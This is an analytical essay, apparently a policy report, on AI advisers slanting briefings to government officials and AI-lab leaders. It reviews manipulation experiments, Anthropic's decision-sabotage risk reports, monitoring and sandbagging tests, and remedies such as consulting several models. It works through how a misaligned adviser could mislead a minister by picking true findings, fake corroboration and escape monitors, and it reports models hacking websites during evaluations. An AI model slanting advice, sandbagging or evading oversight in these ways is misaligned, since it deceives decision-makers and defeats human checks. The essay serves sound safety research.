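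Because of the same tendency, if five officials brief a minister and each tells the tool who the reader is, all five drafts may lean towards his known view, so that he hears five people agree with him. Courtiers have always slanted their advice to please, but they usually know they are doing it, whereas an official who names the minister thinks she is only giving the tool useful context. She can check for a slant by asking again without the name.

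### How far slanted assistants move people

Three experiments used assistants built with a deliberate slant and measured how far people followed them. All three found large effects, but the participants were not making real decisions.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three assistants, all built on GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a quarrel with a friend). Each scenario had four options, one best and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

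The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The second had a secret goal of steering the user to one particular harmful option. It scored 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three received the participant's personality traits.

| Outcome after the conversation | Neutral | Secret goal | Secret goal and tactics |
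|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Giving the AI adviser a secret goal was enough to raise harmful choices by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of scenario. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% against 35.8%, a difference of about 27 points.) Adding a list of tactics did not increase the effect. Someone who wants to slant an adviser therefore needs only a sentence or two of instructions and no knowledge of psychology.

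Most participants did not notice the hidden motive. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of those with the secretly motivated assistant called it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one, and 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. That share was 29% with the assistant that used tactics. The tactics made the motive easier to spot but did not make the assistant more effective.

The neutral assistant also moved many people to worse choices, including 28% of those in the purchase scenarios. Some of them probably switched at random among four plausible, unbranded products, which suggests they held their first preferences loosely. A minister with a settled view would presumably be harder to move. The participants also had nothing at stake.

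*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, tested the effect of poisoned sources in a tool's retrieval together with system instructions to reframe what it retrieved. Briefing tools are most exposed to this combination. The decisions were artificial and had known right answers, so the researchers could count mistakes. They compared people who used the tool with AI agents that decided on a person's behalf.

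In the worst cases, the manipulation cut people's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the agents' by 28, though the typical loss was smaller. Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people in the manipulated group recognised that the tool had manipulated them, and only 40% corrected their first decision when they saw new evidence. Agents corrected theirs in 93% of cases, but they also raised false alarms about honest tools 48% of the time, against 30% for people, so having an agent do the checking would introduce other errors. *The Illusion of Choice* does not separate the effect of the poisoned sources from that of the instructions, so defenders can't learn from it which mattered more.

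*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to government decision-making. Its 299 American participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 and were not told of any bias. In one task, they learned about obscure political topics from the assistant. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing leftover city funds among four services. They submitted a first split to the assistant for comment, discussed it and then made a final allocation.

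People moved towards the assistant's politics even when those politics opposed their own. The table shows the average change from first to final allocation, in percentage points of the money, for people whose politics differed from the assistant's.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative assistant | Republicans with the liberal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
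| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Every change is in the direction of the assistant's slant, though the last is small enough to be chance. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, people of both parties who used the conservative assistant had about four times the odds of a more conservative shift compared with those who used the neutral one. The liberal assistant had no additional effect on these topics, because the neutral one had already moved both parties to the left. Fisher and colleagues did not intend their neutral control to move anyone. Either it had a slant of its own, or the topics looked more appealing once people understood them.

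The three assistants used similar methods of persuasion, appealing to values and authority about equally often, but they emphasised different things. The conservative one wrote more about security and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one more about investing in an equitable society. An official who checked every sentence of such advice might find nothing false.

Just over half of the participants with a slanted assistant (54%) recognised the slant, and they moved about as much as those who did not. This suggests that labels and warnings might do little to protect readers, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from noticing the slant, and people who noticed may have differed from the start. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less affected on some questions, but they too may have differed in other ways.

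An AI summary can sway readers even when no one intends it to. Researchers at UC San Diego asked people whether they would buy a product after reading either its original reviews or an AI summary of them. With positive summaries, 83.7% said they would, compared with 52.3% for the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The effect may differ for decision-makers, because shoppers have little to lose and, as UC San Diego notes, three of the six models tested were small. But people who read a brief are also reading a summary, usually without seeing the originals.

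AI advice can also reduce bias. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults worked through four scenarios designed to trigger known errors, such as throwing good money after bad. Some had no AI help, some could click for it, some saw it by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice sometimes slowed people down enough to avoid a hasty mistake, but it could also give them a plausible but bad reason for a poor choice. The results depended on the tool's design and on the bias.

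### Whether officials would move as far

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public recruited online. Experts should be harder to fool because they know more, and the West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the comparison group.

The best evidence on people with professional knowledge comes from medicine. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Across the eight models tested, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one in an average of 2.8% of trials. With GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models, they did so in 2.4% of trials and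 corrected a wrong answer in 25.6%.

On that evidence, ordinary AI advice helps people with some expertise far more than it harms them. But nobody had slanted these models, so the average is weak evidence of how well people resist a slanted one. In the trials where the participant was right and the model was wrong, which are more relevant here, participants gave up their correct answer 10.3% of the time. That is much less often than in the experiments with deliberate slant, but the comparison overstates the experts' resistance. Many of the wrong analyses came from small, weak models, and the analyses were fixed texts that could not respond to objections and that nobody had designed to mislead.

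Cheng and colleagues coded participants' explanations for changing their answers and found that the most common pattern, in 58.9% of coded cases, was deference to the AI as an expert source. One participant dropped a correct answer because a single phrase in the analysis made another option seem more likely. Participants' medical backgrounds were self-reported, and they initially got fewer than half the answers right, so practising specialists might do better.

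Policy work differs from these exam questions in ways that could increase a slant's effect. Officials often ask an AI tool about subjects they do not know well. Expertise can settle a medical exam question but not how to divide a budget between schools and police, and the slant in Fisher and colleagues' budget task affected choices of that kind. The experiments also measured the effect of a single conversation, with an average of five exchanges in Fisher and colleagues' study, while an official may use the same tool every day for years. Repeated use could help officials recognise the slant or make it seem normal to them, but none of the experiments tested this.

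Government has other checks against slant. An official's manager may ask where a claim came from, other departments will object if a recommendation hurts them, and lobbyists and journalists will attack a weak case in public. These checks work best on contested subjects, and much less well on routine papers that nobody outside the department reads or when the objectors use the same tool.

The participants in these experiments knew they were talking to a machine, and some became suspicious of it. But a minister reading a colleague's paper may not know that an AI tool contributed to it.

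Even a much weaker effect on officials could be important. An official who moved only a third as far as the Democrats did on education would probably still describe her allocation as her own judgement, but it would have shifted by 1.9 percentage points, or £19 million in a budget of £1 billion.

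## How a misaligned system could use an adviser's position

A misaligned system would slant its advice to serve its own aims, whereas the slants described so far served a company, a government, a hidden patron or the user's own expectations. It might try to avoid replacement, gain access to more computing power, or weaken the rules that let people inspect it. It could pursue these aims in a brief on AI regulation or on which supplier a ministry should choose.

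A misaligned system could do serious harm only if it had the capability to change a reader's decision without arousing suspicion, a tendency to use that capability for its own ends without being asked, and an opportunity to do so, with important people reading and acting on what it writes. Evidence about one of these is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If researchers order a model to mislead people and it succeeds, they have measured its capability but have not learned whether it would mislead people unprompted. A model that behaves well in a laboratory's tests may be harmless, or it may never have had an opportunity worth taking.

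### From good advice to influence

The politician imagined in *Powerful misaligned AIs* mistakenly trusts his AI adviser because it has so often been right. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser has hidden aims. Also suppose that an adviser would answer ordinary questions well 98% of the time whether it was honest or had hidden aims, because ordinary questions don't affect those aims. After 200 good answers, he should be much more confident that the adviser is competent, but he should still put the chance of hidden aims at 5%, since each answer was equally likely either way.

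At this stage the misaligned system has only been useful, as an aligned one would have been. The two would differ only on questions that touch the misaligned system's hidden aims. Decision-makers usually have no answer of their own to compare on those questions, which is why they asked. People also tend to treat competence and loyalty as one quality, trustworthiness, so a record that proves an adviser's competence makes them more confident of its loyalty.

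An AI adviser controls what a decision-maker sees, as a chief of staff does with a minister's papers. Redbox left material out because of a fixed cut-off, not to favour a particular result. A newer model that does its own searching chooses the search terms, which documents to open, when it has enough, and which findings to include. A misaligned system could use any of these choices to slant a briefing without making a false statement, and each choice would have an innocent explanation.

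An AI adviser can reverse a decision-maker's conclusion just by choosing which findings to show her. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that compulsory outside inspections of AI models would prevent accidents. There are ten relevant findings, six in favour and four against. Each one in favour should double the odds, and each one against should halve them. If she saw all ten, the odds would be 2⁶/2⁴, or 4 to 1, and she would be 80% confident that inspections work. An adviser acting to avoid inspections could show her the four findings against and only one in favour. The odds would then be 2/2⁴, or 1 to 8, and her confidence would be 11%. If she asked for more evidence in favour, the adviser could give her a second favourable finding, which would raise her confidence only to 20%.

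Every sentence in that brief would pass a fact-check. The minister would discount it heavily if she knew the adviser had chosen the findings to serve a purpose, but she doesn't know there were ten to choose from. The adviser needs some skill to judge which evidence will persuade her, though probably less than it would need to keep a complicated lie consistent.

A disloyal human aide can slant only the papers he handles, but every copy of a model has the same dispositions, so many copies could slant their answers in the same way without agreeing on a plan. If one in a thousand of Redbox's 30,000 weekly messages touched a subject relevant to the model's goals, it would have had 30 chances a week to slant an answer, or more than 1,500 a year, in departments that rarely compare the answers they get. But each slanted answer would also give someone another chance to notice.

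In the last step, the report and letters seem to corroborate the adviser's warning about the politician's aide, but they all trace back to the same AI. Three departments that pass on one tool's answer count as one source, even when the tool's errors are accidental. A misaligned tool would be worse, because its errors would fall on the questions where it had the most to gain, and all the apparent confirmations would repeat them.

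Corroboration is also the hardest step for the system, because the copies that wrote the report and the letters must lean the same way without contradicting one another. The essay assumes that models from different companies collude. If they don't, a rival company's model might not corroborate the report.

### Slow adoption, stubborn people and exposed lies

The essay considers three objections. One is that institutions adopt new technology slowly, so an AI system may never reach the position the argument depends on. The essay replies by citing signs of hasty adoption, chiefly at the Pentagon. These show access to the models and enthusiasm for them, but not that anyone's decisions depend on them, and the earlier figures on federal pilots and Redbox messages suggest that most use is still light.

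An AI system could influence one person without a whole government adopting it. Germany's digital minister, for example, took up chatbots without waiting for his ministry. Slow adoption by governments is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI system could soon shape a government's general outlook, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could shape the outlook of a few enthusiastic ministers.

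The scenario suggests how an adviser could influence politicians despite their stubbornness. The adviser changes what a politician believes about the facts, such as whether his aide is loyal, without attacking his convictions, and he then acts on the values he always had. This works poorly where he has evidence of his own, and much better on subjects where he has no settled view. Someone who has worked with an aide for fifteen years will not drop her over a few letters. In the budget experiment described earlier, Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the position of an assistant with the opposite politics, but they were dividing invented money and had no past decisions to defend.

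A selective adviser would rarely need to lie, because it can mislead with sentences that are each true. This lowers the risk of being caught in a lie, which would end the adviser's career, but omissions get exposed too. If a minister rejects inspections and an opponent then reads out five findings she never saw, she will want to know why her briefing left them out. Omissions are least likely to be exposed in obscure matters that nobody outside the department follows, or in decisions whose results never become clear.

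Deliberate deception by an AI system is harder to recognize than deception by a human adviser, because users know that models make mistakes. An official who catches a false or lopsided statement from an AI system will probably put it down to ordinary error. If a human adviser misled her twice on the same subject, she would start to wonder about his motives.

### What models can do when told to mislead

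Anthropic tested how well people resist this kind of adviser when its models were much weaker. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, Benton, Wagner and colleagues (2024) asked participants to make a business decision in a fictional scenario, using written evidence and an AI assistant. Some participants had an assistant with a hidden goal of steering them to the wrong choice. An aggressive version pushed more openly than a subtle one.

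The manipulative assistants led more people to the wrong decision than honest ones did, but they also made people more suspicious. The subtle version aroused less suspicion but misled fewer people, so in 2024 a model struggled to be both persuasive and inconspicuous. Warning participants to look out for suspicious behaviour considerably reduced the harm. The researchers had set the model's goal, so the test measured only its ability to manipulate people.

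That trade-off looks weaker in later experiments. In a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant with a secret goal led participants to make many more harmful choices, and few noticed its motive. The earlier and later tasks are too different to compare directly, and people choosing among four unfamiliar fitness trackers are easier to influence than people who have evidence in front of them.

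In June 2026, researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because people gave up money.

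The result means we can no longer assume that a skilled human would always argue better than the machine. It is weaker evidence about the influence of advice. Someone who asks for a donation is openly trying to persuade, so the listener can be on guard, while an adviser has influence partly because the reader doesn't think of a briefing as persuasion. A summary may sway a minister more easily than a debate would, or less easily, because she has staff, time and opponents. The study also isn't evidence that models try to persuade people without being asked, since a model that argues well on request may have no tendency to do so.

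Anthropic's evidence on covert behaviour mostly concerns a different skill. In its October 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) reported three tests of how well the model could do harm undetected.

- In SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an innocent task and a harmful side task without a monitoring program noticing. When it wrote out its reasoning, it could not stop itself from mentioning the side task.
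- In a research test, it had to perform worse on purpose without a weaker model catching it. Its work was usually either obviously sabotaged or good enough to be harmless.
- In a strategy test, it had to misbehave rarely enough to slip past spot checks. It did extremely badly in the most realistic versions, but was somewhat competent when it could easily tell monitored work from unmonitored work.

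Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in any of them.

None of these tests checked whether a human reader would notice that a summary was slanted. The first two catch a model mainly through clumsy actions or its written reasoning, and slanting a brief may involve little of either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that a model deliberately underperforming in research might not reason about it in writing when the motive and method are both obvious from the context, which would leave monitors nothing to detect. The motive and method for dropping an awkward finding from a summary can be just as obvious.

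### Decision sabotage in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic calls the political version of this danger "decision sabotage within major governments". A model that can shape "the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers" uses that position to steer government actions in its own interest, which could be more access and power or something more idiosyncratic. The definition excludes sycophancy, such as flattering a minister, because a sycophantic model is not pursuing a plan.

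Anthropic has rated this danger in two successive reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and was written as practice for reports that the company expected its safety policy to require later. The second report, from February 2026, mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6. Both list reasons why the danger is small and rate how much reassurance each reason gives.

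| Reason for reassurance | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent aims of this kind (tendency) | Strong | Strong |
| Governments make limited use of the model (opportunity) | Strong | Moderate |
| Monitoring would catch it | Moderate | Weak |

Both times, Anthropic described the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. But by February, the case concerning governments relied much more on tendency than before, because that was the only reason still rated strong.

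The reports give little explanation for the lower ratings. In both, Anthropic writes that it can observe customers much less than its own staff, but thinks operators would have a fairly good chance of spotting clumsy or inexplicable recommendations, yet the grade for monitoring changed. Both also describe governments as conservative about new technology and note that AI lacks a reputation for great reliability. Anthropic wrote in October that this caution would prevent the "extremely widespread adoption" that the danger required, and in February that it would likely prevent "high-leverage adoption". But a system with few users can still have high leverage if those users are influential.

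Anthropic also relaxed its view of how often a model would have to choose its content strategically, from nearly every opportunity in October to many interactions with decision-makers and their advisers by February. It still classes the required frequency as high, and its conclusion depends on this.

Anthropic gives no figures, but suppose each slanted briefing has a 1% chance of being unambiguously detected. Over 300 such briefings, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Anthropic believes a handful of clear detections would be enough for it to withdraw or retrain the model. A model that misbehaved only in rare, odd circumstances would not slant 300 briefings in a coordinated way. That would require aims that persist across conversations, and Anthropic's tests have found none in Opus 4.6.

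If the chance of detection is 0.1% per briefing, the figure falls to 26%. That may be more realistic for omissions, which look like ordinary editing even when somebody notices them. The chance of detection matters most here, and nobody has measured it in a government.

The argument also depends on sabotage requiring many briefings. Most large decisions pass through dozens of papers and meetings, which supports Anthropic's view. But some depend on a single assessment written in a hurry, such as whether a rival state has broken an agreement. Targeted sabotage of safety research in Anthropic's own laboratory would also take only a few acts, though difficult ones. Anthropic rates the lack of consistent aims as only moderate reassurance against it, because a model might still act badly in an unusual context. By the same logic, there would be no strong reassurance left against decision sabotage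 that needed only a few briefings. Anthropic argues that in the laboratory such contexts are unlikely to coincide with the best opportunities for sabotage, and it could say the same about governments.

The evidence on whether models tend to misuse such a position comes mainly from Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests a model in many simulated situations for signs of hidden aims. Few of these tests resemble government work. Anthropic says it ran "a few very lightweight assessments" before concluding that a model's behaviour would not change much if it were managing information for a government. In February it added that adversaries might deliberately plant a hidden behaviour, such as the hidden loyalties described earlier. It thinks such an attack is unlikely to succeed, but says its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder. Simulations outside the advisory setting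 give reason for caution, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in summer 2026 that frontier models acting as agents sometimes engaged in sabotage or deception, or helped with fraud.

An adviser that misbehaves only when it has something to gain would be especially hard to find through testing. In August 2026 Anthropic distinguished pervasive misalignment, which is likely to appear in tests, from misalignment that depends on context. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi objects that the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has enough leverage to gain a lot. A minister's private conversation about AI policy could meet both conditions.

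### Whether governments still rely on Claude as little as Anthropic assumes

Both reports list their assumptions and the events that would cast doubt on them. One assumption is that no major government relies heavily on a Claude model in a way that would let the model "heavily influence high-stakes decisions". In October, the listed event was a credible report that a language-model system from any company was being used this way in a major government where Claude is deployed. In February, this was changed to Anthropic gaining credible evidence of such use.

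The change of wording makes Anthropic responsible for noticing heavy reliance, which may be difficult because the company says in the same report that it has limited visibility into government use. It also expects major governments to use Opus 4.6 "to a substantial degree". This is consistent with the assumption, because a government can use a model a great deal for drafting and translation without letting it influence large decisions. But the assumption depends on a boundary between substantial use and heavy reliance that Anthropic does not define.

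Some evidence counts against the assumption. British trade officials and Germany's digital minister have used Claude in the ways described earlier. Anthropic also provides a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, lightly retrained to refuse less, for classified government work that often involves national security.

None of this shows that a model heavily influences high-stakes decisions in any government. The trade department's trial was small, and officials with a model on a classified network might use it only to reformat memos. The public evidence does not show that the assumption has failed, but this is weak support for it. Governments publish little about what officials ask models, so heavy reliance would probably leave few public traces. A government that came to depend on a model for war planning would also have reasons to hide this from both the supplier and the public.

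Outside review has not closed this gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed the October report with access to the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and judged the removals justified on balance (METR, 2025). It also reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and lists decision sabotage among the eight dangers that report considers (METR, 2026). Such reviews can test whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they are a poor way to find out how ministries use a product when the company itself doesn't know.

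METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic for concentrating on the full automation of AI research and overlooking the possibility that research speeds up substantially before then. Similarly, a model might have considerable influence over a government's decisions well before anyone would describe the government as relying on it heavily. In that case, an assumption that governments do not rely heavily on the model would still appear to hold.

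Anthropic's documents have also differed in how they treat this danger. Its April 2026 assessment of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave six dangers their own headings. Decisions within governments had no heading and could at most have come under "other pathways". The risk report of August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July, again lists eight dangers, including "undermining decisions within major governments".

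That report raised Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi adds that Anthropic's own argument still supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose the higher grade because it had become less certain of that argument. The argument's central claim is now that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's monitoring and testing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

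Anthropic still expects use outside the company to be smaller in volume and more cautious than its own, so the argument from limited opportunity still broadly holds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. That report, which covers the most capable models, has therefore had the least outside scrutiny of the three.

### Laboratories that assess models with their own models

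A misaligned model has its best opportunity to misuse an adviser's position when it advises the leaders of an AI laboratory. Anthropic expects its models to get their most powerful access inside the company first. It also thinks aims such as self-preservation would be most salient there, because the company decides what happens to the model and its successors. Laboratory leaders must decide whether a new model is safe to release, and much of the advice they get on that question comes from other models.

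In October 2025 Anthropic explained how Claude models had conducted or scored several parts of the alignment assessment of Opus 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did this either alone or as one of several models whose results the researchers compared. Anthropic's confidence in the evaluators rested mainly on dozens of hours of human review, and also on Sonnet 3.7 having behaved as expected since its release. That was reasonable evidence, because the model had been widely used for months, but an evaluator with a hidden aim would also build up such a track record.

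By February, the evaluator could be very closely related to the model it was testing. Anthropic makes variants of its models that refuse fewer requests, which it needs for tests of dangerous knowledge. The Opus 4.6 variant was in effect a lightly retrained copy of Opus 4.6. To assess it, Anthropic used a similar variant of Opus 4.5 to probe the variant, and Opus 4.6 itself to score the results.

An AI evaluator can fail in two ways. It may share a blind spot with the model it is assessing, so that neither recognises a certain kind of answer as misleading. This is a form of the error correlation discussed earlier and requires no bad intention. Or the evaluator may be deliberately lenient, to protect a related model or a shared aim. Anthropic has looked for this tendency and not found it. It judged Opus 4 very unlikely to choose to ignore clear misbehaviour when acting as a monitor, and the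 model behaved well in a small set of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that those tests often featured "cartoonish" misbehaviour and that the model could probably tell they were tests.

The assessment of the retrained variant shows that training can change an evaluator's standards unintentionally. The training was meant to make the model refuse less, but when Anthropic asked the variant to grade other models' behaviour, it was also much more permissive about cooperation with harmful requests than the ordinary model. It was mildly more biased in its own favour when recommending AI systems to users, which led to some misleading statements. Anthropic says it does not generally use such variants for grading, and it found no sign of deliberate sabotage. However, a laboratory that had not checked for these changes would not have known about them.

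There are still good reasons to use models as evaluators. People cannot read every transcript from an automated assessment, and a weaker model from a different family might miss more. A laboratory can also plant known faults and measure how many its evaluator finds, which is a better test than it could give most human reviewers. However, this test covers only the kinds of faults the laboratory thought to plant.

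Interpretation is harder to test. A model that helps with safety research also suggests explanations for odd results and proposes what to try next. Anthropic expects its monitoring of targeted sabotage to be less effective for "suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results" than for code. The laboratory leader is in the same position as the minister with ten findings. If the model reports that a worrying result was probably an artefact of the test, and gives three true reasons, a busy researcher may not investigate further.

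By its own account, Anthropic increasingly depends on its models for this work. In its October report, it gave moderate weight to the fact that people were still involved in all critical parts of safety research, but in its February report it gave this only weak weight. It also raised its estimate of how much a model that was secretly holding back could delay an experiment or a safeguard, from a factor of three to a factor of four. In both reports, Anthropic assumes that human experts still review critical safety work in enough depth to spot serious problems often enough. Axios reported that by August the company was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

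Anthropic can monitor its models in the laboratory much more closely than a government customer could, yet it has missed conspicuous events even there. As thezvi points out, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during evaluations, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Those incidents left plain traces in the logs. A favourable reading of an ambiguous result would be harder to detect, because it would look like any other paragraph of analysis.

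The August report also includes Claude's review of the report itself. Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's training could have made its tests less trustworthy, since a model can learn to do well on whatever its developer measures. The criticism was useful, and a human reader made a similar one. It is good evidence that Claude can criticise its maker's safety case, but weak evidence about whether it tends to do so, because an adviser with something to hide could still be candid about everything else.

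## Using several models to restore independence

Anyone who doubts an AI adviser can put the same question to a model from another company. The head of an AI laboratory could have a competitor's model review her own model's safety tests, and a minister could ask three models for the same brief. Both would hope that the models make different mistakes.

Comparing two models' answers can reveal an error, even when both are wrong, if the answers differ. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and 10 of the questions they get wrong are the same. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. At that rate, the two models would agree on 76 questions, with 70 of those answers right (92%) and six wrong. They would differ on the other 24, so the user would know to check those.

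A second model can supply what a slanted first model left out. The minister who saw only one of the six findings in favour of inspections would probably see more of them in a brief from a model without that slant. A misaligned adviser also could not easily fake corroboration if it had to come from another company's model.

### What counts as a different source

Changing supplier is the easiest step, but it may not add much independence. Kim and colleagues estimated what makes two models more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8. On Helm, the leaderboard with the 60% average, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By the Helm estimates, two strong models from different companies (each one standard deviation above average in accuracy)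 would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 68% for a strong model and an average one from the same company.

Models from competing companies can be alike because they learned from overlapping web text, as *RAL2M* (2026) points out. They may also be alike because one company trained its model on another model's output. Buyers can rarely check for either.

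Users can give each model different instructions and sources. An official who consults three models can leave the minister's name out of one prompt, so that not every answer leans towards his known view. She can also let one model search the web while another works only from the department's own documents, so that a single altered page does not reach them all.

Varying the question may help more than varying the model. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had a single model answer several interpretations of each question and took a majority vote. The vote usually matched or beat the best single interpretation. When different models voted on the same question, the result mostly fell between those of the best and worst models. The models in each vote came from one family, either OpenAI's or Meta's, so this was a weak test of mixing models from different suppliers.

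People who form a judgement before consulting any model probably differ from the models more than the models differ from one another. They are not fully independent of the models, which learn from human writing. Their judgement matters most on questions with no right answer, such as which trade barrier deserves a minister's time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared choices of this kind and found more agreement among models than among readers. It warns against treating models as stand-ins for the public, because "a population simulated from several models is not several populations." The same warning applies to using several models as advisers.

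### Why a less accurate source can help more

If two sources have error variances *a* and *b*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = (*a* + *b* + 2ρ√(*ab*)) / 4

Suppose a strong model has an error variance of 1, while an analyst and a weaker model each have an error variance of 1.5. The table shows what happens when the strong model's estimate is averaged with one from another source.

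| Sources averaged | Correlation | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | – | 1.00 |
| Strong model and a second strong model | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Strong model and a weaker model | 0.8 | 1.11 |
| Strong model and an analyst | 0.2 | 0.75 |

Averaging the strong model's estimate with a second strong model's cuts the typical error by 5%. Averaging it with the analyst's cuts the error by 14%, even though she is less accurate than the second model. Adding the weaker model makes the average worse than the strong model alone. Adding the analyst would help more than adding the second strong model until her error variance reached about 2, twice the strong model's.

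These numbers are invented. The correlations are close to those in Spiro's comparison of models with human forecasters, but that comparison overstates the difference between the two groups. Nobody has measured either figure for policy advice.

Medicine offers better evidence. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined over 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each physician and each model could list several possible diagnoses in order. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding one physician improved the results of every model. When a model missed the correct diagnosis entirely, individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Two models also agreed with each other more than a model and a physician did, especially when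 both were wrong.

Adding even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, also tended to improve a group of physicians slightly. Adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another physician did.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model would leave fewer gaps for a physician to fill. Zöller and colleagues also think the gains are an upper limit, because an editorial team chose the cases partly for their teaching value. The researchers weighted each model by its accuracy on a sample of cases with known answers. A ministry would struggle to do the same, because it has few past policy questions with known answers.

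### Judging before reading the answer

An analyst adds independent information only if she forms her view without seeing the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment moved it about halfway towards the AI's figure after seeing that figure, and moved it further under time pressure.

Suppose the analyst in the table does this and the minister then averages her revised estimate with the model's. The error variance is still about 0.75, because the model was the better source and now gets more weight. But the typical gap between her estimate and the model's shrinks from 1.4 to 0.7, close to the 0.6 gap between two strong models. The minister would no longer see that a person working alone had reached a very different figure, so he would lose his best reason to investigate further.

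Writing down one's own judgement before seeing the model's answer would preserve that gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the model's answer until the professional has recorded her conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100%. Nobody has yet tested whether this reduces harmful reliance, and the paper acknowledges that it could instead make people cling to a wrong first answer.

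Making a judgement before consulting an AI does not clearly make a person more accurate. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who consulted an AI before making their own diagnosis, clinicians who consulted it afterwards, and clinicians with only conventional resources. Those who consulted the AI first scored 9.9 points higher than the group without it, and those who consulted it second scored 6.8 points higher. The 3.1-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The trial scored each clinician's final answer, so it did not measure what a later reader gains from seeing two separate opinions.

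The person and the AI can also answer separately, with nobody taking advice from anyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which the answer stands if they agree, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides if they differ. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the procedure succeeds in

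(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 82.6% of cases

It needs the second person in 38% of them.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with over 41,000 decisions that people had already made in ten datasets, which covered skin cancer, faked videos, misleading reviews and predictions of rearrest. In all ten datasets, it did better than the usual arrangement, in which a person receives AI advice and then decides. The average gain was 4.45 percentage points. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer accepted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. The procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

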